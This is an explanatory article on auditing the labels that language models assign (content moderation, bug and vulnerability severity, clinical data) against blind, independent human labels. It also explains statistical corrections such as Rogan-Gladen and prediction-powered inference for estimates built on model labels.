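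A model can classify ordinary bugs with high overall accuracy and still miss severe ones. *Bug Severity Prediction in Software Projects Using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared ten methods on bug reports from Eclipse, a programming tool. A small language model was the most accurate, at 90.5%, but logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, was best at finding high-severity bugs. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* also used Eclipse reports, and found that a version of Llama 3 trained for the task caught only 36% of the critical bugs. A version of Qwen 2.5 caught 69% of them, but only 21% of the minor ones. If a company investigated only the bugs that this Llama model rated critical, it would leave almost two-thirds of the critical bugs uninvestigated, and its records wouldn't list them as critical.

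These studies cover only software. Models may do better or worse at rating the severity of an outage or a worn part, where sensor readings and physical inspections can provide evidence that a written report lacks.

### Fewer second opinions in the US database

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which security teams and their software use to decide what to fix first. Its entries come from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Until April 2026, NIST aimed to score every vulnerability's severity itself, even when the submitting organization had already supplied a score. NIST (2026) then announced that it would no longer routinely add a second score. It also no longer analyzes every entry. Vulnerabilities that don't meet its priority criteria still appear in the database, labeled "lowest priority".

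The practical case for this change is strong. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and disclosures in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). The inspector general found that almost 80% of the participating organizations already included scores with their submissions, and estimated that minimizing NIST's scoring would save about $800,000 over two years. A vendor may also know things about its software that NIST's analysts can't see.

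But a second score also served as a check on the first. NIST officials told the inspector general that submitters might supply biased scores, and the inspector general replied that NIST had provided no evidence of this. Comparing submitters' scores with independent scores for the same vulnerabilities could provide such evidence, but the new policy produces fewer independent scores. NIST may still step in when a score clearly conflicts with the CVSS rules or the public facts.

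NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities, and it lets users request an analysis by email. These requests, like appeals in content moderation, can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices.

A high severity score can attract attention that a low one doesn't, as a batch of invented vulnerabilities showed in the summer of 2026. Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities online, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database program. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog found AI had made up 54 of them, yet they had reached the government's database. JFrog's *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* explains that the code described in the SQLite entries did not exist in the listed versions or was unrelated to the supposed flaw, and that the sample attacks did nothing.

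One of these entries had a severity score of 9.8. The software company Red Hat first gave it 10.0 and soon lowered this to 7.6, which is still high, although the flaw didn't exist. The scores were apparently based on the description, because anyone who had tried the attack would have seen it fail. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, seems to have rejected the whole batch once JFrog published its findings, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. If whoever invented the flaws had described minor ones, fewer people would have had a reason to test them.

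### Model ratings in official records

The organization GCVE already includes in its vulnerability records a severity level that a small language model called VLAI guesses from the vulnerability's description. GCVE (2026) argues that even a non-authoritative guess can help with initial sorting, and it keeps the guesses distinct from the original data. On GCVE's page for one older SQLite flaw, the record shows a VLAI severity level but otherwise has "No CVSS data available". Anyone who relies on that record for a severity rating has only the model's guess, but can see that it came from VLAI.

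NIST is moving toward automation too. It told the inspector general that it was exploring ways to automate severity scoring, and NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced that work had begun on AI agents to help analysts add information to the database. TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* reported that the agency has also asked the public which parts of vulnerability management AI could automate and which should stay under human review. These statements don't establish that a model now assigns official severity scores.

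None of the organizations or studies discussed here has reported using a model's severity ratings to test a later model. The closest documented case is Wahi's code-quality benchmark, in which a model scored most of the reference examples. But severity ratings could easily come to be used this way. In *CVE-LLM*, Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a medical device manufacturer's past vulnerability assessments. If the manufacturer adds the model's ratings to that history, its next model will learn from them.

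Researchers also use government ratings as ground truth. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), for example, tested four language models on 384 vulnerabilities and scored the models against CISA's annotations. If an agency began to publish ratings made by language models without labeling them as such, researchers running this kind of test would unknowingly be scoring models against model output.

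## How to design an audit with independent human labels

To find out how often model labels are wrong, an organization that relies on them needs qualified people to label some of the cases without seeing the model's answers. It also needs to choose those cases regardless of whether anyone has noticed a problem. A shortcut at any step can allow the model's answers to influence the reference labels.

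Suppose the social network's model classifies 100,000 posts a month under the harassment rule, and the company can afford to have people check 1,000 of them.

### Sample from every case

The company should stop changing the system before it draws the sample. Otherwise engineers may adjust the model to the audited posts and then report a score that describes only those posts. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) presents a dataset that language models extracted from hospital discharge summaries. Its developers froze the extraction software before the final check and did not correct the entries they reviewed. The measured accuracy, between 92.2% and 99.8% depending on the section, is therefore also evidence about the entries nobody checked.

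The company then draws a probability sample from all 100,000 posts, including those the model rated harmless, because the violations the model missed are among them.

Many organizations review only the cases that users appeal or that the model marks as uncertain. This finds errors with little effort, but it misses those that the model makes confidently and no user appeals. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had Claude models use patients' records to answer questions for a national registry of heart procedures, and instructed them to decline when unsure. The models declined 43 of 4,214 questions and answered about 380 wrongly, so someone who reviewed only the 43 would have seen none of the wrong answers. On questions about when an event happened, the models were right only 62% of the time but declined 4.9% of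 the time.

### Use a second model to decide where to look

Reviewers find more errors if they check more of the cases where errors are likely. Disagreement between two models helps identify these cases, since Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree most on texts that also divide people. Most models also changed their answers more often on these texts than on other texts when the prompt was slightly reworded, so a company with only one model could reword its prompt and see which labels change.

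Suppose a second model disagrees with the main one on 10,000 of the 100,000 posts. The company checks 500 of these and 500 of the others:

| | Models disagree | Models agree | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Posts checked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Main model's errors among them | 150 (30%) | 10 (2%) | 160 (16%) |
| Estimated errors in the whole group | 3,000 | 1,800 | 4,800 (4.8%) |

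The 16% is far too high as an estimate of the model's error rate, because half the sample comes from the difficult tenth of the posts. Weighting each post by its chance of selection, as Pinterest does, corrects for this. A checked post stands for 20 posts in the first group and 180 in the second:

error rate = (150 × 20 + 10 × 180) / 100,000 = 4.8%

An audit of the disagreements alone would have missed about 1,800 errors, more than a third of the total. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 10 posts. Using the second model's labels as the reference would have been worse, because the company would have counted 10,000 errors, 7,000 of which were the second model's own mistakes, and still missed the 1,800.

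*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes the same limit. Its researchers reread the cases where a model and the human annotators disagreed, and found that the annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 cases for one OpenAI model and 13 of 31 for another. They point out that one can't simply raise the models' scores by that amount, because the annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them.

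The company can also give some posts a higher chance of a human check than others, as long as it records the chance for each post. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests such a method on simulated data, with a target of about 2,000 human checks among 10,000 items.

Using more models makes it easier to detect possible errors, but their combined labels are still not an independent reference. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using examples that 100 people had each labeled. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges, and their combined verdict was not meaningfully better than that of the best single model. Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5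 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

A different type of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of judge. Checking for low confidence or disagreement between the two would have missed those errors. Dietz and colleagues recommend excluding the vote of any panel model related to the system under test, but warn that models trained on overlapping data may still share a bias.

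### Keep the model's answer out of sight

At least two qualified people should label each sampled post independently. With one label per post, the company can't tell whether experts agree. The labelers must also work without seeing the model's label, because Schroeder and colleagues found that people who see a suggestion tend to adopt it.

A check that isn't blind can miss errors even when it covers every decision. In *From Pain Relief to Multidimensional Outcomes*, a review of research on spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain, two of the researchers each checked all 5,719 AI-assisted decisions about which studies to include. One changed 4 decisions and the other changed 9, which gives a kappa of 0.995 between them, but they changed none of the same decisions. If each change corrected a real error, each researcher missed every error that the other found. A standard method for estimating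 a total from two independent searches gives (4 + 1) × (9 + 1) − 1 = 49 errors, rather than the 13 they found, though this estimate is very uncertain because there was no overlap.

Removing the model's answer from the reviewers' files is safer than asking reviewers to ignore it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an experiment on altering a language model's internal workings, an outside annotator received a form that omitted each answer's experimental condition and how software had pre-sorted it. The social network's form should also omit indirect clues, such as a risk score. Reviewers should not consult a chatbot either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares JEV, a specialized judge model, with GPT-6, let human annotators use reference works, calculators and code, but not language model assistants.

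Matheson and colleagues had two certified specialists answer every registry question blind to the model output, then discuss their differences and agree on an answer. The specialists had agreed on about 98% of the questions before the discussion, while the models matched the final answers fully or partly on 89%. The researchers argue that the models' errors on hard questions were therefore probably not due to real ambiguity. But they did not record how often the specialists agreed on each type of question, and the 98% includes many easy ones. The main test also covered only 25 patients, and two of the researchers work for the company that ran the study.

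Blinding is harder when people grade text that a model wrote. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* removed model names, logos and timestamps from the answers, but acknowledged that raters might still recognize a model's style. Reviewers who label users' posts don't have this problem, since they see nothing the model wrote.

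Some teams will still have people approve a model's suggested labels because they believe it is faster. For these teams, Dietz and colleagues propose planting wrong labels among the suggestions and rewarding reviewers who catch them. The share of planted errors that reviewers miss indicates how often they approve labels without thinking. Dietz and colleagues do not test this proposal. A randomly flipped label is probably easier to spot than a model's plausible mistake, so reviewers who catch most planted errors may still miss many real ones.

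The essay *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* suggests having people work on some cases first, then using AI to extend their work to similar ones. This saves them repetitive work without showing them an answer first.

### Settle disagreements without giving the model a vote

If two reviewers disagree, a third expert should decide. The company should keep the first two labels unchanged, because it can measure agreement only from labels given before any discussion. In the pancreatitis study, a third gastroenterologist read each disputed answer and both ratings, then set the final score, but the researchers calculated agreement from the original ratings.

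The company may also want a third opinion when both reviewers disagree with the model, since two people can make the same mistake. The third expert can see all the proposed labels and the reasons for them, in random order and without being told which came from the model. Adding some cases on which everyone agreed prevents the expert from inferring that every case is disputed. JEV-as-a-Judge included such control cases, but its final adjudicator saw a case only if a language model disagreed with the first human annotator, so nobody would have caught a mistake that the model and the annotator had both made.

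*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) shows how a model's answers can determine its own reference labels. Two of its researchers reviewed cases where language models' answers conflicted with a dataset's labels, at first without seeing each other's answers. When they disagreed, they looked at the original label and the models' answers and discussed the case. If they still disagreed, a majority of five votes decided the label: the original label, the two researchers and the two models. On a yes/no question, the researchers' votes then cancel out, so whenever the two models agree, their answer becomes the reference label.

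Since forced choices can favor the wrong judge, the form should also let an expert mark two labels as equally defensible.

### Keep one gold set fixed and refresh another

If the model's error rate rises from 5% to 8% between two audits, the model may have changed, or users may have invented insults it doesn't recognize. Two gold sets help separate these explanations. The first contains, say, 500 posts labeled with special care, and the company runs the model on them every month. The posts and labels stay the same, so if accuracy falls by more than the model's usual variation, the model's behavior has changed, perhaps because its supplier updated it. The company regularly replaces the posts in the second set with recent ones. If accuracy falls only on this set, the posts have probably changed.

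Nobody who trains the model or writes its prompt should see either set. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a trusted organization keep part of a test hidden, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Sending the fixed set to an outside supplier's model every month also partly exposes it. If accuracy rises sharply on the fixed set but not on new posts, the model may have been trained on the fixed set.

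The experts' standards can also shift. To check for this, the company can slip a few posts from the fixed set into the experts' ordinary work once a quarter and compare the new labels with the old ones.

The company should repeat the full audit whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the rule. As Pinterest's experience showed, a new model can detect far more or far fewer violations than the one it replaces. Before a planned change, the company should run the old and new versions on the same blind sample. After a rule change, experts have to relabel the affected posts in the gold set, but the company should keep the old labels with the version of the rule used to assign them.

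### Store how each label came about

An audit loses much of its value if the database keeps only the final label. The record for one audited post might look like this:

| What to store | Example | Why someone may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the final label | Majority of three reviewers | To separate human labels from model labels |
| Model's answer, with model and prompt version | No violation; model 4, prompt 12 | To trace an error to one version |
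| Rule version | Harassment rule of March 3 | To avoid judging old labels by a new rule |
| What each reviewer had seen | The post and its thread, no model output | To know whether the label can be used to test a model |
| Individual votes | Violation, no violation, violation | To find disputed cases |
| Written dissent | "She is quoting a message she received" | To check whether the minority knew something |
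| Later outcome | User appealed, post restored | To find evidence that contradicts the label |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 180 | To weight the post correctly |

Posts outside the audit need only a few of these entries, and software can fill in most of them. Reviewers have to write only the dissent, and one sentence is usually enough.

*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models apply written rules and justify their decisions, shows the benefit of keeping the original labels when people relabel responses. Software first labeled whether each justification was complete, and people then relabeled 720 of the 3,564 test responses. They disagreed with the software on 93 (13%). Because the researchers had kept both sets of labels, they could repeat their analysis on the same 720 responses with the human labels and see which findings changed.

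### How much work an audit takes

Two labels for each of 1,000 posts make 2,000 judgments. Suppose the reviewers disagree on 25% of the 500 posts where the models disagreed, and on 5% of the other 500. Then 125 + 25 = 150 posts, or 15% of the sample, go to a third expert, for a total of 2,150 judgments a month. The number of people this requires depends on the kind of case:

| Time per judgment | Hours a month | Full-time staff, at 130 hours of labeling each |
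|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (a short post) | 36 | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes (a patient's triage notes) | 179 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes (a technical fault report) | 1,075 | 8.3 |

These times are assumptions, and they don't include training or maintaining the gold sets. The company also needs at least three qualified people, even if the work adds up to less than one full-time job, because the third expert can't be one of the two who disagreed. Still, having two people label all 100,000 posts would take 93 times as many judgments.

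If each judgment takes half an hour, an organization may have to check fewer cases or check them less often. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, two audiologists rescored only 50 of the 804 grades that Claude Opus 4.5 had given to other models' answers, because their time was limited. They couldn't see Claude's grades, the names of the models or each other's scores until both had finished. The researchers describe the result as an audit and a calibration, not as definitive proof that the grader is accurate. They sampled high and low grades about equally, so estimating overall agreement for the 804 would require reweighting the 50.

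Another way to save money is to involve people only in the later stages of testing. Dietz and colleagues describe how Canva, a design software company, rejected bad changes to its search engine using artificial queries that each had one known right answer, then tested the remaining changes on real users. This works because the first stage requires no judgment, so the method offers little help with harassment or triage, where labels depend on judgment.

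Moderation audits also expose people to disturbing material, especially if the sample favors disputed posts. Dividing the 2,150 judgments among ten reviewers over 20 working days limits each person to about 11 a day. The company can also let reviewers skip subjects they find distressing, as long as someone else labels those posts. Otherwise, the most serious violations will be missing from the results.

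### When the experts are less accurate than the model

An audit allows for people being wrong, and careful reviewers can find that the model was right. In JEV-as-a-Judge, human reviewers examined 69 disagreements between JEV and GPT-6 on one benchmark. They sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. On two benchmarks, the existing labels had understated GPT-6's lead over JEV, by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points. Blind human labels can therefore correct errors that understate the better model's lead.

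The people in that study could run code and look things up, but this is of limited use for deciding whether a joke is harassment. For judgment calls, the company can give its auditors more time and context than ordinary reviewers get, and choose people who know the communities involved. If the auditors and the model still disagree after adjudication, the audit has found two different readings of the rule. Someone responsible for the rule then has to choose between them, and can't do so by comparing accuracy scores.

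### Withhold the model from some reviewers

If reviewers normally see the model's suggestions, the company can hide them at random to measure how much the suggestions influence decisions. The model still runs on every case and stores its answer. Tossing a coin for each case can give misleading results, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, because reviewers who see suggestions on half their cases may work differently on the other half too. They may come to rely on the model, start to ignore its warnings or gradually learn when to trust it. Each of these patterns biased the result in the simplified models Wang and Baiocchi examined.

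They recommend randomizing reviewers. Some always see the suggestions, some never do, some start seeing them at different times, and others stop at different times. This makes it possible to separate the effect of a first suggestion from the effect of getting used to suggestions:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

For example, suggestions might raise a new user's accuracy by 5 percentage points, while months of use lower it by 8, for an overall loss of 3. Auditors can also compare reviewers who stop using the model with reviewers who never had it, to see whether those who lose its help do worse. This comparison would test lost skill better than the Polish colonoscopy study, which could only compare two periods.

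The method needs enough reviewers to fill all the groups, gives less precise estimates than simpler designs, and assumes that the model doesn't change during the trial. Wang and Baiocchi developed it for tools that recommend one of two decisions, though they expect the same ideas to apply to language models. Of 274 randomized trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 accounted for changes in people's behavior as they used a tool. One earlier experiment studied a judge who decided whether to release defendants before trial. A test found no sign that earlier cases affected later ones, but it may have been too weak to detect an effect.

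Decisions that reviewers make without the model are also blind labels, and they take little extra work to collect because they are part of the reviewers' ordinary work. Labels from reviewers who have never used the model are the safest. Each case usually has only one label, though, so the company would still need second opinions on some cases.

Later outcomes, such as an attack on a supposedly minor software flaw, can supplement an audit but rarely replace it. Quick treatment or repair can prevent the outcome, and no later event determines whether a post was harassment.

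### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has rules on data, human oversight and feedback loops for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. As of December 2026, these rules do not yet apply, and none of them requires blind labels or an independent human reference.

*Article 10*, in the European Commission's text, covers the data used to train and test a system. Developers must manage how they label the data, where they get it and what they assume it measures. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", but the article doesn't specify who decides what counts as an error. Developers must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. That seems to include a triage model whose suggestions end up in the charts used to test the next model.

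The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override it and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness is a weaker safeguard than blinding, since a reviewer can know about anchoring and still be influenced by it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they are confirming an answer the system has already given. The two-person rule has some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

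The European Commission's *Article 15* text addresses feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after release. Developers of these systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs affect future inputs. A hospital that occasionally trains a new model on an old model's labels might fall outside this rule, although the data rules could still apply to the new model.

The EU postponed these duties in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI built into regulated products. The copy of Annex III on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists emergency patient triage systems.

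According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the delay occurred partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows these standards can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. By then only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, so developers still had no official standard for what counts as adequate labeling.

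## How to correct model-based figures with a small human sample

An organization with blind human labels for a random sample of cases can use them both to count its model's mistakes and to correct figures that it calculated from model labels on all its cases, such as the share of posts that break a rule. Rogan and Gladen devised the simplest correction in the 1970s for medical screening tests. Newer methods need fewer assumptions, but all of them depend on the quality of the human sample.

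### How labeling errors distort a rate

If r is the model's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate, then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

The measured rate includes both the violations the model catches and the harmless posts it wrongly flags. Suppose 0.1% of the social network's posts break a certain rule, and the model catches 90% of violations (r) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts (f). Among a million posts, it catches 900 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 999 harmless posts. The measured rate is about 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, although the model labels 99.9% of posts correctly.

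Measured percentage changes are also too small. If violations fell by half, the measured rate would fall by only about a quarter, because the false alarms would remain.

Missed violations matter much less here. A model that caught only half of the violations would still measure 0.15%. Dobi and colleagues show that false positives and missed violations cancel out at a true rate of f / (1 − r + f), which here is about 1%. The model's figure is too high below that rate and too low above it, so a company can't correct its figures by always subtracting the same percentage.

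### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the right answer, 0.1%. But the company has to estimate r and f, and a small error in f changes the corrected rate a lot. If it estimates f as 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate is about 0.16%.

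Such a mistake is easy to make. If experts check the model's labels on 10,000 truly harmless posts, they can expect only about ten false positives from which to estimate f, and by chance they might find 5 or 15. The corrected rate would be 0.16% with 5 false positives, 0.04% with 15, and negative with 19 or more. To estimate f to within a tenth of its true value with 95% confidence, they would need to check about 380,000 harmless posts.

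*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between true cases and non-cases. Here the rule gives about 50 harmless posts for every violation. Pinterest corrects its published rate only if f is at least about a tenth of the measured rate, or if the model's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect.

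The denominator, r − f, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeler and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, by only about 11% when J is 0.9 but fivefold when J is 0.2.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't require separate estimates of r and f. It starts with the model's average over all cases, then adds the average difference between the human and model labels in a random sample:

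estimate = model's average on all cases + (human average − model's average, both on the sample)

Suppose a model rates 100,000 maintenance tickets and calls 12% of them severe. Treating these labels as correct would give a 95% margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points. Engineers then label 500 of the tickets, chosen at random, without seeing the model's answers. They call 15% of the sample severe, and the model calls 11% of it severe. The corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%, which is far outside the 0.2-point margin.

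The margin for the new estimate depends mainly on how often the engineers and the model disagree. If 7% of the sampled tickets are severe only to the engineers and 3% only to the model, then

margin = 1.96 × √[(0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04²) / 500 + (0.12 × 0.88) / 100,000] ≈ 2.8 points

The first fraction is the uncertainty about the correction, and the second is the much smaller uncertainty about the model's average. The engineers' labels alone would give 15%, with a margin of 3.1 points. The 100,000 model labels therefore improve precision only slightly.

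The estimate is right on average even if the model is inaccurate. A bad model gives a wider margin, which can exceed the margin from the human labels alone. If the engineers and the model disagreed on 20% of tickets instead of 10%, with the same averages, the margin would be 3.9 points.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss by deciding how much weight to give the model. It is easiest to understand if one writes the estimate in a different order:

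estimate = human average on the sample + weight × (model's average on all cases − model's average on the sample)

The model calls 12% of all tickets severe but only 11% of the sampled ones, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few severe tickets. The weight determines how far to adjust for this. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction amounts to a weight of 1/J. All four estimates can therefore come from the same labels:

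| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 15.0% | 3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 0.65 | 15.6% | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 16.0% | 2.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0 | 17.0% | about 5 points |

The model identifies only 53% of the tickets that the engineers call severe, so J is about 0.5 and the Rogan-Gladen correction is the least precise. There is little reason to use it when a fresh random sample of the same tickets is available.

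None of these methods makes a small sample adequate for a very rare problem. In the example of posts with a true violation rate of 0.1%, using PPI++ with 10,000 randomly chosen human labels would still leave a margin of error of almost 0.05 percentage points, about half the rate. Sampling risky posts more heavily, as Pinterest does, helps more than improving the correction formula.

### When the human sample is old

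Human labels are expensive, so the company may want to reuse the 500 labels next quarter. Suppose the true share of severe tickets has risen to 30%, but the model still catches 53% of them and wrongly flags 3.5% of the others. It now labels about 18.5% of tickets severe. Adding last quarter's difference of 4 points gives 22.5%, which is much too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 30%.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it remains valid when the true rate changes, provided r and f stay the same. Basic prediction-powered inference assumes the sampled cases come from the same population as the rest, so its estimate can be wrong if the true rate changes.

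But r and f often change too. Suppose half of this quarter's severe tickets concern a new kind of fault that the model always rates as minor. The model would then label only 10.5% of tickets severe, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would give about 14%. The company would report an improvement even though the share of severe tickets had almost doubled. It could not detect this from the old labels with any formula.

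*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a method that uses the judge model's error rates in the estimate and can let those rates differ between parts of a test. This would help if, for example, the model were worse at rating electrical faults than mechanical ones and the mix of the two changed. The method would still need some information about the model's errors on any new kind of fault.

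### Comparing two systems

Corrections are riskier when a company uses model labels to decide which of two systems is better. Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered the questions, and a third language model judged whether each answer was correct.

On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, was poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: its J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge's uncorrected labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased this erroneous gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points that appeared to rule out a tie.

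Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model avoided the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points just excluded the true difference.

The models were small, and biology was chosen as a difficult case. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge was not clearly better at grading one than the other. The correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model, and the interval excluded a tie.

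The same problem arises when a classifier shares errors with the model that supplied the reference labels. In the earlier example, one classifier is 97% accurate with independent errors, and the other is 92% accurate with errors related to the labeling model's. The labels are right 92% of the time. If a company measured the labels' error rates on the first classifier and applied them to the second, it would calculate the second classifier's accuracy as 102%. Error rates measured on the second classifier would give the correct 92%, though less precisely, because J falls from 0.84 to about 0.37.

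For classifiers, this need not double the human labeling, since the company can run both on the same labeled posts. When the systems write their own answers, as chatbots do, people usually have to grade each system's answers separately.

### Differences between groups

Researchers and managers often want to know what a label is related to, rather than how often it occurs. They may ask whether one factory's tickets are severe more often than another's. Model labels can mislead them even if overall accuracy is high.

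Suppose 15% of tickets are severe at both factories. The model catches 80% of the severe tickets from the first factory, but only 50% from the second, where engineers write shorter reports. It never labels a non-severe ticket as severe. If both factories have the same number of tickets, the model classifies about 95% of them correctly, yet it labels 12% of tickets as severe at the first factory and 7.5% at the second. With thousands of tickets, a standard statistical test would find this difference significant, even though the true rates are equal.

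Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a similar problem. With labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They propose a method called design-based supervised learning, which replaces each label with an adjusted one before the analysis:

adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

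This applies to cases that people labeled. All other cases keep their predicted label.

In the ticket example, each ticket had a 1 in 200 chance of selection. In the simplest version, the prediction is the model's label, 1 for severe and 0 for not severe. If the model calls a sampled ticket not severe and an engineer calls it severe, the adjusted label is 0 + 200 × (1 − 0) = 200. In the opposite case, it is 1 + 200 × (0 − 1) = −199. These values make no sense for single tickets, but each corrected ticket stands for 200 tickets like it. The adjusted labels for all 100,000 tickets average 16%, the same as with prediction-powered inference. An analyst can also use them to compare factories or to estimate the effects of several factors at once.

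In the full method, a statistical model predicts each case's human label from the language model's label and other information about the case. Each prediction comes from a model trained without that case's human label, so that overfitting doesn't bias the correction.

The method works even if the language model is badly biased, as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for the human sample. The chance can differ between cases. The audit, for example, checked 1 in 20 of the disputed posts and 1 in 180 of the others. Egami and colleagues report that, across 18 datasets, the method's estimates had low bias and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

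### How often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much this matters in practice. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

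Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference, conclusions based on GPT-4o's labels were wrong 31% of the time. For the smallest models, the error rate was about 50%, close to what random labels would produce.

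Higher accuracy helped, but it did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable. These percentages may not apply to today's models, which probably make fewer errors. Some of the disagreements may also come from mistakes in the human labels.

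Baumann and colleagues also showed that researchers could easily cheat by picking a model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. They recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

With only 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers would have found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time. Combining human labels with uncorrected model labels raised this rate to between 30% and 40%. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced false findings to the intended level, but they increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

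That is a serious drawback for anyone looking for small effects, but the corrections did not destroy information the researchers had. A few hundred human labels often can't establish a small difference, and uncorrected model labels hide this by making the margin of error look much smaller than it is.

### How many human labels a model can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what such corrections can achieve. With simple random sampling and yes/no labels, no method that is right on average can make a human label worth more than

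1 / (1 − correlation²)

labels, where the correlation is between the human and model labels. In the ticket example the correlation is 0.57, so the 500 human labels can be worth at most about 740, however many tickets the model rates.

The limit is stricter when measuring a new system's accuracy. If the judge is no more accurate than the system, the squared correlation is at most one half, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, and usually by less. For the 97% accurate classifier and the 92% accurate labels, 1,000 human labels with the judge would be about as useful as 1,280 without it. In experiments on two popular benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge could more than double the effective number of human labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

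A model judge can save more human labels if judging is easier than doing the task. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system under test, the ceiling on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. This might happen when a strong model checks a small, cheap classifier. It is less likely when the task is itself a judgment, such as deciding whether a joke is harassment, because the judge then has to do the same task as the system.

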